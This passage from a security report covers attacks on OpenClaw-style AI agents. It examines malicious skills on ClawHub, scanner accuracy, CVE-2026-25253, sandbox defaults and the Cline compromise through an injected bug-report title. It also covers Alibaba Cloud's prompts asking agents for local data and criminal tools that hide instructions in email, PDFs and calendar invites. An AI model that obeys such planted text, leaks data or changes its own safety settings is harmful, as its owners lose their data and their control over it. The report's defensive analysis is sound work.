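Their exact figure was 26.1%, and they estimated that the true share was between 23% and 30%. They used "vulnerability" broadly, for deliberately harmful code, careless code and anything else that could enable harm. A skill could count as vulnerable for not specifying the version of an outside software library it needed. Legitimate security-testing tools also raised the total, since they do dangerous things by design. The researchers thought that patterns in 5.2% of all skills strongly suggested malicious intent.

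Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for intent more directly in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a second study with the same first author. They took 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January, searched them for suspicious patterns, and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated environments containing fake credentials as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. A single actor imitating well-known brands was responsible for more than half of the malicious skills.

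The 5.2% in the first survey is about 1,600 skills, ten times the 157 that the second study confirmed in a collection three times the size. A dangerous pattern is therefore weak evidence of intent. The 157 is a minimum, though, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the researchers did not run the skills that matched no pattern. A company should still care about the 26%, since an attacker can exploit a carelessly written skill, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are attacks.

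### ClawHavoc and other campaigns on ClawHub

The share of malicious skills was much higher on ClawHub in its first weeks. The Hacker News (2026) reported an audit by Koi Security, which named the largest campaign ClawHavoc. VirusTotal, in *From Automation to Infection* (2026), and OpenSourceMalware published separate counts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, later cited a count by the security firm Bitdefender.

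| Finder | Published | Malicious skills found | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | February 2026 | 341, of which 335 were in ClawHavoc | 2,857 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February 2026 | Hundreds, including 314 from one publisher | More than 3,016 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Early 2026 | 386 | Not stated |
| Bitdefender | Early February 2026 | About 17% | Skills from the first few weeks |

These counts can't be added together, because the firms were searching the same registry at about the same time. Trend Micro found that the malicious skills it identified largely overlapped with Koi's. Koi later raised its total to 824 as the registry grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia.

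Most of the skills tricked users into installing malware in the same way. VirusTotal examined one that offered data from Yahoo Finance. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, but its instructions required the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. On a Mac, a script downloaded Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

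The agent makes this old trick more persuasive. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the model passes on the installation instructions as if they came from the owner, and the user then runs the command. OpenClaw's restrictions on commands don't apply, because the agent isn't running it.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined a larger collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) required a fake helper program. It attributes the similarity to a few large campaigns and describes most of the attacks as conventional malware delivered through skills. Ordinary antivirus software can therefore still help once the program reaches the employee's machine. For example, sixteen security engines recognised the Mac program that VirusTotal found.

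Trend Micro found that the code of skills deleted from ClawHub remained in its GitHub repository, and that other sites also offered those skills. *MalSkills* (2026), a wider search in March, confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that claimed to have security checks.

### Scanning the registry

In February, OpenClaw began having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal looks for known malicious files, and a language model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that the scan finds benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw also appointed O'Reilly as its lead security advisor.

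Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two targeted traders with Macs and used a fake helper program, as ClawHavoc had. Another contained 22 MB of padding, which made one of its files too large for many scanners to process.

The remaining two skills made money through the agent's own behaviour. One fetched a product list from its publisher's server before answering any financial question, then recommended products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from the launch of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These examples show that harmful skills could pass the scans, but not how often they did.

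On 1 June, OpenClaw announced further checks developed with Nvidia. Each skill now has a Skill Card that records who published it, what it can do and what the scans found. Nvidia's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. ClawScan, which is built on an OpenAI model, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on SkillSpector's findings, VirusTotal's results, a search for risky code and the publisher's history. OpenClaw has since added a scanner from Tencent. Digital signing was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote their paper.

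ClawHub had 67,453 skills at the end of May. ClawScan rated 206 of them malicious, 25,504 suspicious and the rest clean. The malicious share, 0.3%, is far below the 12% Koi found in February, but the methods differ, and no human had checked most of ClawScan's verdicts.

The three scanners agreed much less than Koc and colleagues had expected. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills, and all three flagged only 468. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector raised concerns about three quarters of the suspicious skills. Koc and colleagues explain that VirusTotal looks for harmful files and SkillSpector for risky instructions and permissions, so a registry relying on either one would miss much of what the other finds.

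### False alarms

ClawScan's "suspicious" label covers 37.8% of the registry. It means users should review a skill before trusting it, not that the skill is harmful. One suspicious skill was a remote control for Roku devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through channels it didn't properly disclose.

In a post with figures up to 30 April, Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in the past month on ClawHub, a registry of free skills. According to OpenClaw, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Steinberger didn't say how many skills the system had marked, so these figures don't give an error rate, but they show how much work false alarms create.

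Independent researchers found the same problem in Cisco's scanner, but their results varied widely depending on how they set it up. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it in November on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested several scanners in fixed configurations in August.

| Test | Scanner and setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
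|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system, with a sandbox run | 85% | 8% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, static analysis | 0% | 0.55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% |

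The two tests used different skills. Truong-Le and colleagues also adjusted some scanners' alert thresholds on practice examples, while *MaliciousSkillBench* left the settings unchanged. The static setting probably puts SkillSpector at a disadvantage, because ClawHub runs it with a language model as well. A company can't rely on any one published detection rate and would have to test the configuration it plans to use.

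False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. If 30 of 10,000 skills were malicious, which is close to ClawScan's share, Cisco's scanner would catch about 27 of them at the rates in the first row, but it would also flag about 5,500 harmless skills. Staff reviewing that many would soon start approving them without much thought. The system by Truong-Le and colleagues would flag about 830 harmless skills and miss about two more malicious ones than Cisco's. Most of the improvement came from running skills in a sandbox, because this gave evidence of what they tried to do. These estimates are rough because the test included only 60 harmless skills.

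### What scanning cannot catch

A scan covers only what is in the package at the time. In the ClawHavoc attacks, the harmful program was on another site, and the attacker could replace it without changing the skill. The skill that recommended financial products also depended on a list its publisher could edit at any time. Daily scans of the skills' files would miss both kinds of change. Unit 42 recommends watching for connections to addresses that a skill's documentation doesn't mention, which can reveal such changes after installation.

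Scanners also mostly read text and code. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) hid harmful instructions in the teaching images of 36 skills and ran five scanners on them, including Cisco's. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills, and most alerts were about material that was also in the clean versions, not the hidden instructions.

Some harmful skills contain nothing malicious. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill, written in good faith, that directs an agent to a program that erases a company's live systems if the agent chooses the wrong option. A scanner may flag the program as powerful, but it can't determine whether the agent will use the program correctly.

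O'Reilly told The Stack that reading a skill's files can't show whether it is safe, because the effect depends on how the model interprets them. Running the skill in a sandbox gives better evidence, since it tests the skill and a model together. But Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one run without harmful behaviour doesn't prove a skill safe. The agent may take different actions the next time, and a company that switches to another model would have to repeat the test.

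## Does the danger lie in the design, in the bugs or in the settings?

Most of the attacks on OpenClaw described so far would work even if it had no bugs, because the software carries out the model's tool calls as its developers intended. But OpenClaw has also had hundreds of ordinary software flaws, and many people run it without the protections it offers.

The cause determines who can fix the problem. Developers can fix a bug, which is code that does something they didn't intend, by publishing an update. An owner can correct an unsafe setting. A weakness in the design remains even when the software is fully updated and carefully configured, so a company has to limit the harm or give up the feature that causes it.

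### A bug that needed one click

CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29, let an attacker take over an OpenClaw installation after its owner opened a single link. Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in a web browser. The page stores a token that identifies the owner to the gateway. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker got the owner to open a link to the control page. Where the page expected the gateway's address, the link gave the address of the attacker's own server.
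2. The page connected to that server automatically and sent it the token.
3. A web page belonging to the attacker, open in the same browser, used the token to connect to the real gateway. The gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, but the browser was running on that machine, and the gateway didn't check which website had started the connection.
4. The gateway now treated the attacker as the owner. The attacker could turn off approval requests, move commands out of the sandbox and run programs on the machine.

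The attack did not involve the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. The owner's sandbox would not have helped either, because the attacker could switch it off. Installing the update removed the flaw.

The *OpenClaw Security Report*, by the security firm CertiK, describes a wider pattern behind such flaws. The gateway had treated access from the local machine or network as proof of identity, which attackers could exploit in several ways. That assumption suited OpenClaw when it began as a program that one person ran at home on a trusted machine.

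Bugs can also increase the damage a prompt injection can do. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each of moderate or high severity, that together let a model's tool call run code on the host machine. Planted text could make the model produce that tool call. Judging each flaw separately would understate the danger they pose together.

### What the advisories cover

Researchers report flaws in OpenClaw by filing security advisories on GitHub, which the maintainers publish or close. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system they affected.

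| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the advisories described flaws with the same few causes. The chat flaws often arose because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by details that people can change, such as a display name, so a stranger could pass as one. The command rules compared the text of a command with a list, but the same command can be written in many ways, so an abbreviated option, for example, could get a forbidden command past the check.

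The developers can fix each of these flaws, but Suwansathit and colleagues traced them to a more general problem. OpenClaw checked trust separately in each part of the program, and often at each place where the code performed an action, instead of applying one policy everywhere. Fixing one flaw left similar ones elsewhere, and attackers could combine flaws from different parts. This is partly a design problem, but it differs from the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and developers could solve it by reorganising the code.

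The total number of reports is much higher. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that GitHub had recorded 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They had closed a larger share of the reports rated critical, 95 of 109, and published the other 14.

OpenClaw had 535 published advisories in under four months, or nearly five a day. Even if every closed report was worthless, that is a lot of confirmed flaws for a program with access to people's mail and files. Steinberger blamed the security industry for rewarding people who disclose flaws more than people who repair them, and called every numbered flaw in OpenClaw "a career trophy". Security firms do gain publicity from disclosures. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, advertised 15 flaws that AISLE's AI system had found in a couple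 of weeks, but the company also helped to fix them.

The figures also depend on what the maintainers count as a flaw. Under OpenClaw's trust model, they take no action on attacks that use only prompt injection, without bypassing a policy, a login or the sandbox. If text on a web page causes an agent to email a confidential file and the agent has permission to send mail, a report of the attack doesn't qualify. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because the developers have no faulty code to fix. But the advisory counts therefore provide almost no information about the attack that worried Palo Alto Networks most, and a fall in the counts would not show that the attack had become harder.

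A later audit suggests that the code has improved. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, using AI tools and human reviewers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. Version 2026.8.1 and a long-term support release fixed everything that needed action. OpenAI funds the project and employs Steinberger, so the audit was not fully independent of OpenClaw's backers.

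The audit found no critical flaws, but some of those it did find resembled flaws from about six months earlier. By March, CertiK had seen sandbox restrictions that did not carry over to the sessions an agent started, and commands that changed between approval and execution. According to ClawBeat, the audit found permissions that failed to carry through multi-step requests, and differences between what the software checked and what it later did. The audit also led to a recommendation that a long-running agent lose access as soon as its owner revokes it, even in the middle of a task.

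The program also changes quickly. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days, then spent nearly seven weeks on the next. Version 2.0, also numbered 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August with more than 16,000 sets of changes, roughly half of all those ever merged into OpenClaw. An audit done before a rewrite on that scale doesn't cover all the code that exists after it. A company with copies on employees' laptops has to keep installing fixes promptly, and TechSpot reported complaints through July about the gateway failing to start after updates.

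### Agents that anyone can reach

Some installations are dangerous even without a bug. CertiK, using data from before 18 March 2026, reported more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet, in 82 countries. It judged careless deployment to be at least as risky as faulty code.

Counts like this normally come from scans that contact large numbers of internet addresses and look for replies typical of a particular program. They measure how many machines answer, which may be more than an attacker could control, because a gateway that answers may still require a password. The figure also doesn't show how many of the machines belonged to companies, and it is more than eight months old.

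The number of OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet is still surprisingly high, given that a gateway on an ordinary machine accepts only local connections by default. Owners may change this setting to reach their agent from elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's security page, container images, which are ready-made packages for running the program on a server, accept outside connections by default. The project tells owners to require a login when they use these images. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway now refuses outside connections unless a working login is set up, so a new scan might find as many machines but fewer that let anyone in without a login.

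### The sandbox is still off

The sandbox is the most important setting for prompt injection because it limits what a command can do after planted text has misled the model. TechSpot reported that the sandbox was still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0, and the project's *Configuration* documentation also lists "off" as the default.

Later releases don't appear to have changed this. The highlights in the summary of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* don't include a new sandbox default. A user who tested version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini also found the sandbox disabled, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-written summary. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace. OpenClaw's built-in security audit did warn the user, and rated the lack of a sandbox critical when combined with a small model and web access.

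Once an owner turns the sandbox on, commands by default have no network connection, can't alter the main file system and work in a separate folder instead of the agent's usual workspace. These restrictions would have prevented the planted command in the purchasing agent example from downloading the attacker's program. But the agent also couldn't have used a command to fetch a legitimate file or update the employee's own documents. That loss of usefulness may be why the project leaves the sandbox off.

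Owners can also choose a middle setting, "non-main", which applies the sandbox to every session except the main conversation. It suits owners who worry about strangers in group chats. It would not have protected the purchasing employee, who made the request in the main conversation and trusted the agent to read the web.

The OpenClaw project calls its defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of how they restrict access to the agent. They are much looser about what the agent may do once it has accepted a request. The defaults protect users fairly well from strangers who message the agent, but poorly from strangers who write the pages it reads.

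Good settings also depend on code that protects them. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's configuration for its owner. The developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change, but they updated it by hand, and it did not keep up with new settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that a prompt-injected model with access to this tool could make lasting unsafe changes. Rapid7, a security company, describes a similar flaw, CVE-2026-45001, in versions before 2026.4.20, where the unprotected settings included the sandbox policy and the gateway's login.

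Design, bugs and settings all contributed to these flaws. The design let an agent edit its own configuration, and a bug left sensitive settings unguarded, so the agent could end up with an unsafe setting that the owner never chose. A list of the few settings an agent *may* change would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because every new setting would have been protected by default.

### "One trusted person per agent"

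Steinberger's main defence is that critics often mistake OpenClaw's purpose for a flaw. He wrote that it is built for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools with them. He mocked reports that found only that the agent runs commands, or that somebody who already has the owner's token can misuse the agent. He thinks groups and companies should use separate agents and credentials for people who don't trust one another, and turn on the sandbox.

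He applied the same argument to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper that drew wide attention in February. By his account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures". He objected that they had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He wrote that the paper later included a short acknowledgement that the guardrails were off, but that the headlines did not change.

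The objection is only partly convincing. Disabling guardrails makes the agents less secure than a normal installation, so the study can't show how often a normal one would fail. But the researchers' setup was close to the standard one in two ways. Ordinary users don't get a sandbox unless they turn it on, and by default their agents can run commands without approval.

Steinberger has a stronger point about the number of people involved. The study had twenty people attack six agents, which is not a use OpenClaw supports. But this resembles what could happen if a company put one agent in a busy chat channel where colleagues, contractors and guests could all write to it. The study is therefore better evidence against sharing an agent than against one person using it alone.

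*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) draws on reports from users and developers instead of staged attacks. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dating from January to July 2026, and 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub site. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might be relevant. Human reviewers then kept 162 of those posts and 180 of the GitHub issues because they described a concrete security concern.

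The researchers matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Most involved failures of access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution. One Reddit post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and too little logging. Akhond and colleagues concluded that these were recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs.

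The study doesn't measure how common such problems are. People tend to post when something worries them, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit each weakness. They rejected about half of the labelled GitHub issues, which gives some support to Steinberger's complaint about poor reports. The study's strength is that similar failures appeared in both users' accounts of their own installations and developers' accounts of the code, so a few badly run experiments can't explain them.

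One of its examples involves only a trusted user, who asks OpenClaw to find the fault in a project on their own computer. The agent searches the configuration files and reads one that contains passwords. The passwords then enter the model's context and possibly its answer, where the user may not have wanted them. Akhond and colleagues reconstructed this from a Reddit report, using dummy passwords.

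### When the trusted person opens the hostile page

The one-person rule applies to people who give the agent orders. It is a good defense against strangers who message the agent, and separate agents suit colleagues with different access rights. But in indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't give orders through the chat. The trusted person asks the agent to read an email or a web page, and the attacker's text enters the context as part of a legitimate request, which the gateway can correctly confirm came from the owner.

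An agent that reads the web takes in text from its owner and from the author of every page it opens. The one-person rule limits only the first source. It also doesn't protect against a malicious skill that the trusted person installs or a false rule that the agent has saved in its memory.

OpenClaw's own guidance on prompt injection treats the content itself as a threat, whoever sends the request. A 4 February draft of OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) rated the remaining risk from indirect injection as high because the model may ignore the warnings placed around outside text. It gave the same rating to data theft through the web-fetching tool, which could contact any external address. The draft recommended a list of permitted addresses and separate contexts for running untrusted content.

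Under OpenClaw's trust model, owners should assume that an attacker can manipulate the AI model. They should first decide who may talk to the agent, then limit where it can act, so that a manipulated model can do little damage. This advice is sound and largely answers the charge that the developers misunderstood the problem. But while the default settings restrict who can talk to the agent, they leave most of the limits on its actions to the owner.

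In the purchasing example, fixing every known bug would not have stopped the attack, which used the shell as its developers intended. Turning on the sandbox would have contained the command, but the planted page could still have led the agent to write a false summary or misuse any other tool it had. The design makes this kind of attack possible, and the settings largely determine how much damage it does. Bugs matter most when they let an attacker in without involving the model, as CVE-2026-25253 did, or remove a limit the owner had set.

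Steinberger's rule would cover more of the danger if companies applied it to content as well as people. They could do this by separating the agent that reads outside material from the one that acts, as Cheng and Tsao did. The owner of an OpenClaw installation would also have to restrict messaging between agents, because agents on the same gateway can message one another by default. Otherwise, a misled reading agent could pass the attacker's request to the agent that has the tools.

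## Have these attacks happened outside demonstrations?

Yes, but there are very few publicly confirmed attacks. In the best-documented one, someone stole a publishing credential from the makers of the coding tool Cline in early 2026, probably by planting instructions in a bug report that an AI agent read. Most other published cases are either researchers' tests or malicious instructions on websites with no evidence that any agent followed them.

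The cases fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. a demonstration, in which researchers attack a test account or their own copy of a system
2. hostile text on a live website or in real mail, with no sign of a particular victim
3. an attempted attack, in which hostile text reaches a real target's agent
4. an attack with confirmed victims

Demonstrations are by far the most common. They include EchoLeak, the later Copilot leaks, and the attacks on tools such as ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported daily in August 2025. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises his reports. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

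This section leaves out accidents because they involve no attacker. The malicious skill campaigns on ClawHub targeted real users, but they mostly tricked people into running a fake helper program, which is not prompt injection.

### The attack on Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to respond to bug reports on their GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went directly into the model's context, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January and tried for more than five weeks to get Cline to act.

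Khan had tested the attack on his own public copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On 28 January, an unknown account filed a report on Cline's real page. The report's title, copied from Khan's tests, contained an instruction to install a helper package that would run the attacker's script during installation. About five minutes later, the account closed the report and renamed it "user error".

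The bug-report agent didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline, so the attacker had to steal them from another automated job. GitHub lets a project's jobs share a store of files called a cache. The script could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could steal that job's publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for the main releases.

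Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm, a registry developers install software from. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw.

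| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted instructions in a report's title | Bargury recovered the deleted report from a public archive | Confirmed |
| The agent ran the installation command | It did so in all of Khan's tests on a copy | Probable |
| The attacker altered the shared cache | Khan found failed nightly jobs, from 31 January to 3 February, with traces typical of a known cache-attack tool | Probable |
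| Someone obtained a publishing token | Cline admitted that the token was exposed and still active | Confirmed |
| Someone published a tampered release | Cline confirmed it | Confirmed |
| Developers' machines received OpenClaw | The release was downloaded, and Microsoft saw a rise in OpenClaw installations | Confirmed, but the number is uncertain |

The evidence is weakest for the second and third steps. Khan thought the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in, but couldn't be sure. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, from a firm that sells software for checking packages, notes that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token. Bargury was more confident and attributed the whole chain to the account that filed the bug report. The timing and the copied wording make that the most likely explanation.

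The tampered release was available for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and quotes Microsoft as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. These figures don't support the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), because one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

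The harm to users seems to have been small. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that everything else in the package matched the previous release, that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected, and that "no malicious code was delivered". OSV's public database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) nevertheless classifies the release as malicious. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but these developers hadn't asked for it, and SafeDep points out that the same method could have delivered a password stealer.

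Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic, which invited such attempts. The Cline attack still belongs in the fourth grade, because neither Cline nor its users had agreed to take part. It is evidence that letting any agent both read strangers' text and use a shell is dangerous. OpenClaw was only the program the attacker chose to install, so the attack is not evidence that anyone misled an OpenClaw agent.

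### A supplier's instructions to its customers' agents

The clearest attempted attack came from Alibaba Cloud, which admitted on 2 December 2026 that its service had sent customers' AI agents instructions to hand over local data (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

A developer had been using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when some ordinary queries began to return a long block of English text instead of an answer. It contained a request for the agent to provide information that the queries didn't require: the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

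The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't disclosed whether it received any. It said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop delivering such countermeasures as prompts. A high request rate doesn't fully explain the text, because the developer could later trigger it with a single request.

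The developer's checks pointed to Alibaba Cloud's own servers, not a tampered copy of the tool. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company's admission confirms the text's source. A list of approved sites would not have protected the customer, who had every reason to approve the supplier.

### Hostile text on the open web

Several groups searched for planted instructions on public websites in 2026. In the most detailed survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of one month's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Google searched several months of the same archive for known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches,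 and had people check the results.

Two security vendors, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and Forcepoint, reported what their own monitoring had found. Forcepoint's findings are in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

| Survey | Pages searched | Injections found | Theft or destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion, plus targeted searches | 15,387 | 13 sought data and 157 tried to run commands |
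| Google | 2–3 billion in each monthly archive | Not stated | A small number sought data, and some tried to delete files |
| Unit 42 | Not stated | Total not stated, with 12 cases described | 14.2% aimed to destroy data |
| Forcepoint | Not stated | 10 verified examples | Included theft of access keys and destruction of data |

Injections were rare in the broadest sample, the Common Crawl data, where Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The share that counts as malicious depends on the definition. They classified 58% of the injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, but most of those were only instructions to produce useless output, such as a list of random numbers. Others were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to detect bots. Only about 1% were attempts to run commands, and fewer than 0.1% were attempts to obtain data.

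Most of the text was crude. 95% of the injections came from 54 templates, and when the researchers tested such text on 13 models, even the weaker ones followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. Google also found little sophistication. One apparent attempt at data theft was a website owner's experiment, and the attempts to delete files looked mostly like pranks or tests. Attackers had not yet widely adopted the methods that researchers published in 2025.

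Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. But it gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Unit 42 found stronger evidence of criminal intent. In December 2025, it reported a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Two other sites carried hidden instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 described prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use. The scam page therefore belongs in the second grade.

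Unit 42's 14.2% isn't comparable with the 1% from Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42's figure is a share of an unknown total, and a security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious sites than a general archive does.

These surveys also tend to miss the attacks that would most worry a company. They cover public pages, but an attacker who wants a particular firm's data would more likely send an email or a document. The two archive searches began with known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Such a search would have missed the EchoLeak email, which the researchers wrote as if to a human reader.

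### Tools for sale to criminals

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. The article draws on July research by Proofpoint, which sells email security, so the two reports are a single piece of evidence.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes four kinds of generator advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month:

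- The email generator hides instructions in white text on a white background.
- The PDF generator produces an ordinary-looking document, such as a confidentiality agreement, with an instruction to send all the reader's spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal's scanners found nothing wrong with the example.
- The calendar generator puts the instructions in a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and the text also asks the agent to delete the evidence afterwards.
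- The web page generator hides instructions in advertisements, for example in the description of an image. Proofpoint's example was an attempt to steal passwords from local files.

These advertisements show that criminals are interested in such attacks, but not that the tools work, since sellers on these forums can exaggerate. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and doubted whether an agent would process some of the hidden PDF text. Rapid7 found little independent verification of what GhostGPT, another AI tool sold to criminals, could do.

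Proofpoint also plausibly suggests that there have been few attacks because criminals already do well by deceiving people, so most have little incentive to change their methods. It expects more criminals to target agents as companies deploy more applications worth attacking.

### Why the record may overstate the problem

Researchers' findings can be misreported as real incidents. The security firm Capsule Security found that text entered in public web forms could make Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce leak company data, and both suppliers issued patches. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) includes an AI-generated assessment that classifies the finding as an incident with "realized harm". However, the summary describes the discovery of vulnerabilities and names no victim, so on that evidence the finding is a demonstration.

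AI News (2026) similarly overstated Google's survey, reporting that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" when Google had found text on pages but no hijacked agents.

Large totals can mislead for the same reason. *Awesome AI Agent Attacks*, a community list (webpro255, 2026), cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security in which 65% of 418 organisations had a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents within a year. The reported effects include unintended actions by agents, so the figure may cover accidents as well as attacks, and it doesn't isolate prompt injection. The list also cites an OWASP report with 450 prompt injection "incidents" in early 2026. Without a grade for each incident, the total doesn't show how many had victims.

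### Why the record may understate it

A successful theft may leave little evidence, because the transfer can look like normal use and many companies keep no detailed log of tool calls. Bargury could reconstruct the Cline attack because it happened on a public site whose activity others archive. If the same instruction had arrived in a private mailbox, an attacker could have made the agent delete the message, and no outsider would have had a copy.

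Companies that discover a theft often have no general duty to make it public. Data-protection law covers personal data, so the loss of source code or a price list may stay private. Even when a company reports a breach to a regulator, the public may never learn that a planted instruction caused it.

Suppliers can also fail to tell customers about flaws. According to webpro255, researchers used GitHub comments to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub in demonstrations published in April 2026. All three companies paid the researchers rewards, but none published a security advisory. A customer who doesn't know about a flaw has no reason to search old logs for signs that someone exploited it.

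Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos put traceable web addresses and fake credentials into about two million prompts to AI services, and outsiders later used some of these addresses and credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Dragos attributed this to compromised providers and poor handling of data, not to prompt injection. But it detected the leaks only because it had marked the data. Few companies mark the data that their agents can read, so similar leaks could go unnoticed.

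## How often do prompt injections succeed against current models?

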